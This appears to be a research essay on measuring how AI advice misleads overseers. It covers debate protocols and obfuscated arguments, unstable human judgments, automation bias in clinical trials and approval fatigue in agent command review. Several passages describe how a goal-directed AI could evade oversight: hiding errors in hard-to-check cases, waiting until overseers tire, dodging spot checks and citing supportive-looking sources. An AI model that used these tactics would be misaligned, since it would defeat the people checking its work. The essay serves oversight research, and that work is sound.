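Suppose an AI argues for 100 false claims that people would not otherwise have believed. Ordinary judges accept 46 of them. Better-informed judges hear the same arguments and accept 20 of those 46. An experimenter who uses the informed verdicts as the reference will find a gap of 26 claims, although the AI misled the ordinary judges about 46.

If the informed judges' 20 mistakes had been unrelated to the ordinary judges' mistakes, the two groups would have disagreed on about 48 claims, which is close to the true figure. The measurement is badly wrong only because both groups fell for the same arguments.

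Shared mistakes can also make the more misleading of two systems look safer, as in this invented example.

| Out of 100 false claims | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges accept | 46 | 60 |
| Informed judges accept the same claim | 20 | 45 |
| Measured gap | 26 | 15 |

System Y misleads more people but has a smaller gap, because it also misleads most of the people who are supposed to catch it.

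Shared mistakes are hard to detect because they look like agreement. There is also reason to expect more of them from AI systems than from human advisers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI agents did much of the research on AI safety. It argues that when agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents aren't deceptive.

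### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the physics debates described earlier, neither side could find the flaw in some long arguments for false answers. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020).

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A reliable test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. To argue that it has no prime factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that it has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

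Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. A reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

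An honest argument can look the same to a reviewer as a dishonest one. A true conclusion may also depend on hundreds of steps that all have to hold, and an opponent can claim that one is wrong without being able to say which. Spot checks will usually find nothing wrong, whether the argument is honest or not. In the physics debates, even partly written-out honest arguments ran to about 30 statements, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater.

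This threatens reference verdicts most when the expert can only check the AI's own argument, as may often happen when the AI knows more than any available expert. The debaters knew that the conclusions were wrong, so an expert who can work out the answer independently doesn't need to find the flaw to reject the argument. There is little evidence that other experts would also fail to find the flaws. When a reader asked whether anyone had shown them the arguments, the reply was "Not systematically".

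Experts can find at least some flaws in long AI-written arguments. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two experts in the relevant area graded each AI solution to a set of advanced mathematics problems. They often found that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. An expert who knows where proofs tend to fail is much more likely to find a flaw than someone who checks steps at random. But we can't tell from the experts' reports how many flaws they missed.

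### A debate that doesn't require finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a set of rules under which the honest side can win without locating the mistake:

1. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover then breaks that claim down in turn.
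4. After several rounds, a person judges the last and smallest claim directly.

In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to

*d*(*s* − *p*).

Here *p* is the probability the estimator gave the current claim, and *s* is the answer (1 for true, 0 for false) that follows from the estimator's new judgments about the smaller claims. In the last round, *s* is the person's verdict. The prover's accusation is *d*, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

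Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 points. If that claim is then split up in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

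An honest prover can still win because later rounds carry larger rewards. If the estimator keeps lying, eventually either it or the person at the end must give a true answer that contradicts an earlier lie. The reward in that round exceeds all the prover's earlier losses.

But the honest prover needs a *stable* argument, one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where a larger ρ means a more fragile argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold is far more fragile, with a ρ of 1,000.

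The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A reference verdict obtained this way would rarely support a false conclusion, but it could reject a true one that depends on an unstable argument. An AI that persuaded people of that conclusion would then appear to have misled them.

It is unclear how often the method would work in practice. Three researchers found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main proof defined stability, and later joined as co-authors. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. The protocol also assumes that the estimator knows roughly what the prover knows, so a person could not take the estimator's role against a much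 more capable AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes another protocol, describes the 2025 result as covering only problems that can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way.

The person who judges the final claim may also have a systematic bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers rules under which an argument wins only if it would hold up even if a small share of human answers were wrong. A commenter asked how anyone could measure that share on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is a problem for measuring manipulation too.

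### When there may be no settled judgment

Two well-informed people can disagree without either having made a mistake, because they may want different things or make different forecasts from the same evidence. Choosing which research to fund, for example, depends on both what might succeed and how much success would be worth. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but disagreements about values may remain unresolved.

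Judges can also disagree because of how a question is worded. Barnes and Christiano's debaters were sometimes unsure of the correct answer to a physics puzzle because they didn't know which assumptions the puzzle allowed, so the researchers let them ask a separate person what the question meant. Without a similar step, an experimenter might think that judges disagree about the answer when they have only understood the question differently.

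A more basic difficulty is that one person may not give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two collections of human ratings. One rater had scored the same exchange of greetings with an AI 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another had given harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests that meant the same thing, both asking for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of all pairs with equivalent meanings.

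Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who answer without having an opinion from people who form one on the spot, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The first group has no judgment for an AI to distort. An AI can change the answer of someone in the second group just by making one real consideration more prominent, and it's hard to say which answer was the person's own.

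For 18.6% of requests, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. Consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without having thought more carefully, and removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes. The result still shows that a reference verdict can depend heavily on whose answers the researchers keep, but the consistent raters' verdict isn't necessarily better.

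People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had *not* chosen, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these trials. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

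This phenomenon, known as *choice blindness*, is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it may seem. People can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one again. Some participants who hadn't reported the swap gave explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, so people seem harder to fool about views they already hold. But Wu also cites an experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers on political issues shifted how they intended to vote.

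So experimenters can't assume that every judge has a settled view for the AI to change. Besides giving the control group a second look, as suggested earlier, they can question the better-informed group twice to see whether its verdict is stable enough to use.

### Panels and hostile experts

Asking more experts can reduce mistakes in the reference verdict, but not the mistakes they all share. If each of three experts is wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Now suppose each expert is still wrong on 10% overall, but 5% of the questions mislead all of them and only their other mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8%, and adding more experts can't bring that below 5%. Voting by ordinary judges ran into the same limit in the debate experiments described earlier.

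Experts who trained together or read the same sources are likely to share mistakes, and it is hard to know how much to discount their agreement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

Adding AI systems to the panel may make it worse. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. The study describes 13 criticisms that an AI judge accepted although both experts rejected them. AI reviewers wrote most of these, in precise-sounding technical language that apparently persuaded the AI judge. Wu also tested 15 models as judges. Most could tell when someone calmly misreported the model's choice, but when the experimenter pushed back on a choice, the median model abandoned it 91% of the time.

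Another approach is to pay experts to attack the reference verdict, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes that a friendly reviewer might miss. Enough FrontierMath errors surfaced after the original expert reviews to suggest that a determined second search is worthwhile. The attackers should work from the question and its sources as well as the AI's argument, because someone who only checks the steps of an obfuscated argument can miss its flaw. If they find no mistake, that is reassuring only to the extent that they would probably have found one had it existed. An experimenter can test this by planting known errors, although these may be easier to find than errors an AI has learned to hide.

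### Ranges and convergence

When informed people disagree for good reasons, a study can report the distribution of their verdicts instead of choosing one. Suppose 60% of well-briefed researchers would fund project X and 40% would fund project Y. After talking to an AI, 90% of a similar group choose X. No individual's choice can be identified as a mistake, because many informed people also choose X. But the group favors X much more than the well-briefed researchers did, which suggests that the AI influenced some of them by means other than better information.

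Checking only whether each person's answer falls within the range of informed opinion would miss this. A wide range also makes the check easy for a system to pass, and the range may be wide partly because some people have no stable opinion.

Researchers can test whether a settled informed view exists by giving people more information in stages and recording how their verdicts change. The figures in this invented example are the share of people choosing X.

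| Time spent with the evidence | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 58% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| 12 hours | 90% | 60% | 66% |

On question 1, people converge on X, which could serve as a single reference verdict. On question 2, they settle into a split, and an AI's audience should be compared with that split. On question 3, their opinions are still shifting after 12 hours, so any gap between them and the AI's audience would depend on when the researchers stopped.

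The split on question 2 could stay the same even if people changed their minds in both directions. If everyone answered at random with a 60% chance of choosing X, the share choosing X would stay near 60%, but only 52% of people would give the same answer twice. Researchers therefore need to track each person's answers as well as the overall split.

Judges can converge on a wrong verdict. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. A stronger test would give separate groups briefings compiled by different people from different sources, with the facts in a different order. If the groups reach the same verdict, that verdict is less likely to depend on one misleading source or on which facts came first. The AI under test should not help choose the material, since it could lead the groups to the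 same mistake.

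## From the laboratory to the people who oversee AI systems

AI developers already use laboratory results to describe the risks of the models they release. Google first published some of the findings by Akbulut and colleagues in documents that accompanied Gemini 3 Pro. The participants in those studies came from crowd-working platforms and could stop after five exchanges with the model. Someone who approves an AI agent's code, or decides whether a model is safe to release, works under different conditions, so wrong advice may succeed more or less often with that person than it did in the experiments.

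### How real oversight differs

| | Typical experiment | Real oversight | Experiments probably make wrong advice look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Crowd worker or student | Specialist | Too successful |
| Length of contact | Minutes | Months | Not successful enough, if overseers become trusting or tired |
| Task | Trivia or short reading questions | Code and research | Not successful enough if the work is harder to check, too successful if overseers have better tools |
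| Adviser's aim | A side the experimenter assigned | Possibly a goal of its own | Not successful enough, if the system can choose its moment |
| Judge's expectations | Knows the advice may be wrong | Often trusts the system | Not successful enough |

Even a short history with an adviser can affect how persuasive the adviser is. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, participants discussed five questions and learned the right answer after each. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of them if it had been right about all of the first four, and 55% if it had been right about only two. For human advisers, the record made no clear difference (51% and 45%). An overseer may work with the same system for months, which gives them much more time to learn when to trust it but also to fall out of the habit of checking.

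Code and research usually take more effort to check than trivia. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. But overseers also have better ways to check. Unlike the programmers who judged code for Wen and colleagues, a software company can run a full set of tests, ask a colleague or postpone the decision. The relative size of these effects probably varies between workplaces, as results did between countries and subjects in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

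Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. Judges in the debate experiments expected lies. Someone who has used a reliable assistant for a year probably expects the truth and would accept more wrong answers. But an auditor whose job is to find a model's faults may be more suspicious than any of these participants, in which case the experiments overstate the danger.

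The effect of assigning sides is harder to describe, because it leaves out part of the risk altogether. The number of errors that overseers accept is

accepted errors = decisions × share of advice that is wrong × false acceptance rate.

An experiment that assigns sides usually sets the second factor at about a half and measures only the third. It provides no evidence of how often a deployed system would try to mislead anyone. In the debate training experiments, models learned to mislead without being instructed to, but the researchers had set the reward they were trained to earn. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

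### When professionals receive faulty advice

Most of the evidence here on specialists comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

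| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The gaps in the table probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have reached alone. The experiment also can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them.

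*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

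Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set. If the three altered cases accounted for the whole adjusted difference, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

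The comparison group had good advice on every case, so the other group may have done worse because it lacked good advice on three, because the errors misled it, or both. A third group without AI would have separated these effects. All the physicians in the trial had received the training, so the results show that it did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped.

Other studies suggest that wrong AI advice makes people's judgments worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

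Specialists may be less likely to follow an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. If the specialists mostly kept to their own diagnoses, wrong lists would presumably have done them little harm.

Warnings about particular cases seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence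 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so planted errors were probably an easy test for it. If ChatGPT's original answer was right, the other models had a good chance of noticing the error planted in it. But a mistake that all the models share could get a green light, and the physicians might then trust it more than they would have without the warning system.

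### When errors are rare

In the mammogram experiment and the two ChatGPT trials, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong, not counting the initial run of correct suggestions. Many systems in everyday use are wrong much less often. To see what difference this makes, suppose adviser A from the earlier invented example is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and its judges still accept 88% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones.

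| Adviser's answer | Judges accept | Judges reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 836 | 114 | 950 |
| Wrong | 23 | 27 | 50 |

Judges accept only 23 errors, but they also reject 114 right answers. If they later learn the truth about every case, they will find that 81% of their rejections were mistakes and naturally conclude that they should trust the adviser more. They will see even less reason for caution if the 23 accepted errors are never discovered.

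This lesson is reasonable, because the judges reach the right verdict in 86.3% of cases, while accepting everything would give 95%. Catching 27 errors is worth 114 needless rejections only if accepting an error does more than about 4.2 times as much damage as rejecting a right answer. If both mistakes do equal damage and the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same, they will make the fewest mistakes by accepting about 95% of wrong answers. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong therefore probably underestimates how often people will accept wrong answers from a system that is usually right.

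These calculations assume that errors occur at random. An adviser that chose where to make its errors could do more harm without making more of them. Suppose that half of the cases are easy to check, and judges accept 10% of the wrong answers in them. In the other half they accept 82%, so the average is still 46%. If all 50 errors fall in the cases that are hard to check, judges will accept 41 of them instead of 23. The adviser could also wait until its good record had made the judges careless, or save its errors for the decisions that matter most.

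Spot checks are also less useful against an error the system has chosen. Re-examining a random 5% of cases gives a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 50 errors, but a system that misleads its overseers only once has a 95% chance of escaping the check.

Rejecting good advice is also a problem in medicine. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

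### Mistakes the AI makes by itself

Some medical studies leave the AI's own mistakes uncorrected. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then gave a final answer.

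Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA corrected 110 wrong answers, but 23 right answers became wrong. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right in 87.5% of cases, so the physicians, like the judges in the invented example, would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

Their decisions depended heavily on whether CORA's sources seemed to support it. The table covers only cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

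| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.34 when a source seemed supportive and 0.99 when none did. Supportive-looking sources therefore seem to have made physicians more willing to accept CORA's answer without making them better at judging it. However, the second row contains only 48 cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign how supportive the sources appeared, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from physicians simply reconsidering their answers.

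CORA had no instructions to mislead anyone. A system trained to win approval could learn to choose citations that look supportive, and these results suggest that such citations might persuade specialists.

Errors were rarer still in a trial with lung pathologists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 predictions pathologists saw were wrong. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, 12 of which met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

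The twelve cases make up 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the wrong predictions. The 0.2% figure describes the harm at the system's current error rate, while the 10% figure is more relevant to an overseer who worries that the system might start making more errors, or making them deliberately. The 10% figure is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 6% to 17%, because there were few wrong predictions to study.

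### Approving an agent's commands

Some overseers accept an AI's errors without hearing any argument from it, because they have stopped paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

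Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone proves little because, as Anthropic notes, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

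These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic was using its test results to justify replacing manual approval with automatic checks, so it had an interest in the outcome. People who work through 50 requests in a session may also differ from people who stop earlier. Still, reviewing requests is closer to real oversight than taking a quiz, and the decline suggests that short experiments can miss a serious weakness.

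People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. The number of approvals required may therefore be a poor guide to how much oversight takes place.

A user who approves a dangerous command without reading the request has made an error, but that error is not a sign of manipulation. An agent with its own goal could exploit this inattention by waiting until late in a session to request approval for a harmful command, without needing to persuade anyone.

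### Conversations outside the laboratory

Records of ordinary conversations show what people and AI systems do when no experimenter has given them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for *situational disempowerment*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Situational disempowerment occurs when a person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. The concept resembles a departure from the idealized judgment but gives more weight to the person's own values.

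Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values or the facts of their life, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used a language model to rate this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software.

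The AI rarely invented facts. It most often contributed to distorted beliefs by emphatically agreeing with what users already suspected, for example that colleagues or government agencies were following them. Users usually asked for this agreement and built on it. Experiments that assign the AI to argue against someone's first answer can't detect this pattern, because here the AI agrees with the user from the start.

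Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some users had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then came back to say "it wasn't me". Their regret is a kind of better-informed judgment from the same person, made without an experimenter having to arrange it. But people who still believe a falsehood don't regret believing it, and most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them.

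The analysis can identify recurring patterns and the topics where they are common. It cannot show that the AI caused a belief, because there is no record of what the same people would have believed without it. It also cannot track a person across several conversations or show what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low.

Mistakes by the rating model could instead make the estimates too high. Its ratings were within one severity level of the human raters' in more than 95% of the test cases, but the scale has only four levels. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

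The low rate for software is also weak evidence that people who oversee code are safe. The analysis first removed purely technical tool use, and its categories mainly concern delusions, values and personal decisions. A programmer who approved faulty code after reading a plausible explanation might not appear in the counts.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Approval could therefore rise without correctness among ordinary users, as it did among the paid raters Wen and colleagues studied. The proportion of conversations with this potential also appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but it may be because different people started leaving ratings.

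### A study closer to real oversight

A study whose results would transfer better would recruit people who already approve AI output as part of their job, such as engineers who review an agent's code. It would follow them through several months of ordinary work:

1. The AI works as usual, and researchers replace a small share of its output with versions that contain known errors. A separate team stops these before they can do any damage.
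2. Chance decides whether a planted error comes with no explanation, a plain explanation, or the most persuasive of many candidate explanations.
3. Overseers accept or reject each piece of work and state their confidence. They have agreed that planted errors may appear, but they don't know when or how often.
4. Months later, experts review everything the overseers rejected and a random sample of what they accepted. They don't see the AI's explanation or the overseer's decision, and they can use whatever has come to light since.

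If the study keeps the error the same and varies only the explanation, it can distinguish persuasion from inattention. It also needs a control group that assesses similar work without seeing the AI's recommendation.

The study needs both planted and natural errors because each has a weakness. Natural errors are realistic but hard to find. In the example with 1,000 cases, experts who reviewed a tenth of the 859 accepted answers would find only about two of the 23 errors among them. Planted errors avoid this problem but may be unusually easy or hard to spot. One remedy is to plant mistakes the same system has made before and check whether overseers catch them about as often as the natural errors the experts find.

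Errors must also be rare, or overseers will become more suspicious than they would be in normal work. Because errors are rare, the study must be large. Estimating a false acceptance rate of around 46% to within 10 percentage points takes about 95 wrong answers. If 5% of the output is wrong, the study needs about 1,900 decisions, and if 1% is wrong, about 9,500. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same overseer are not independent.

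Researchers could measure the effect of repeated contact by randomly choosing when each overseer first encounters a planted error. Some would encounter one in the first week and others only after three months. If the second group accepts more of the errors, the AI's long record of good work has probably made its members less careful. Comparing the same people early and late would be less reliable, because the work and the AI may change in the meantime.

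The study should also measure more than individual decisions. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that scores for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. For software engineers, researchers could record how long reviews take, whether colleagues catch what a reviewer missed, and how many faults reach customers.

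Even this design would not show what a system with its own goals would do. Researchers could approximate one by letting a second model choose where to plant some of the errors, using only what an agent would know about its overseers. They would plant the rest at random. Comparing how often overseers accept each set of errors would show how much more damage an adviser can do by choosing where to place them.
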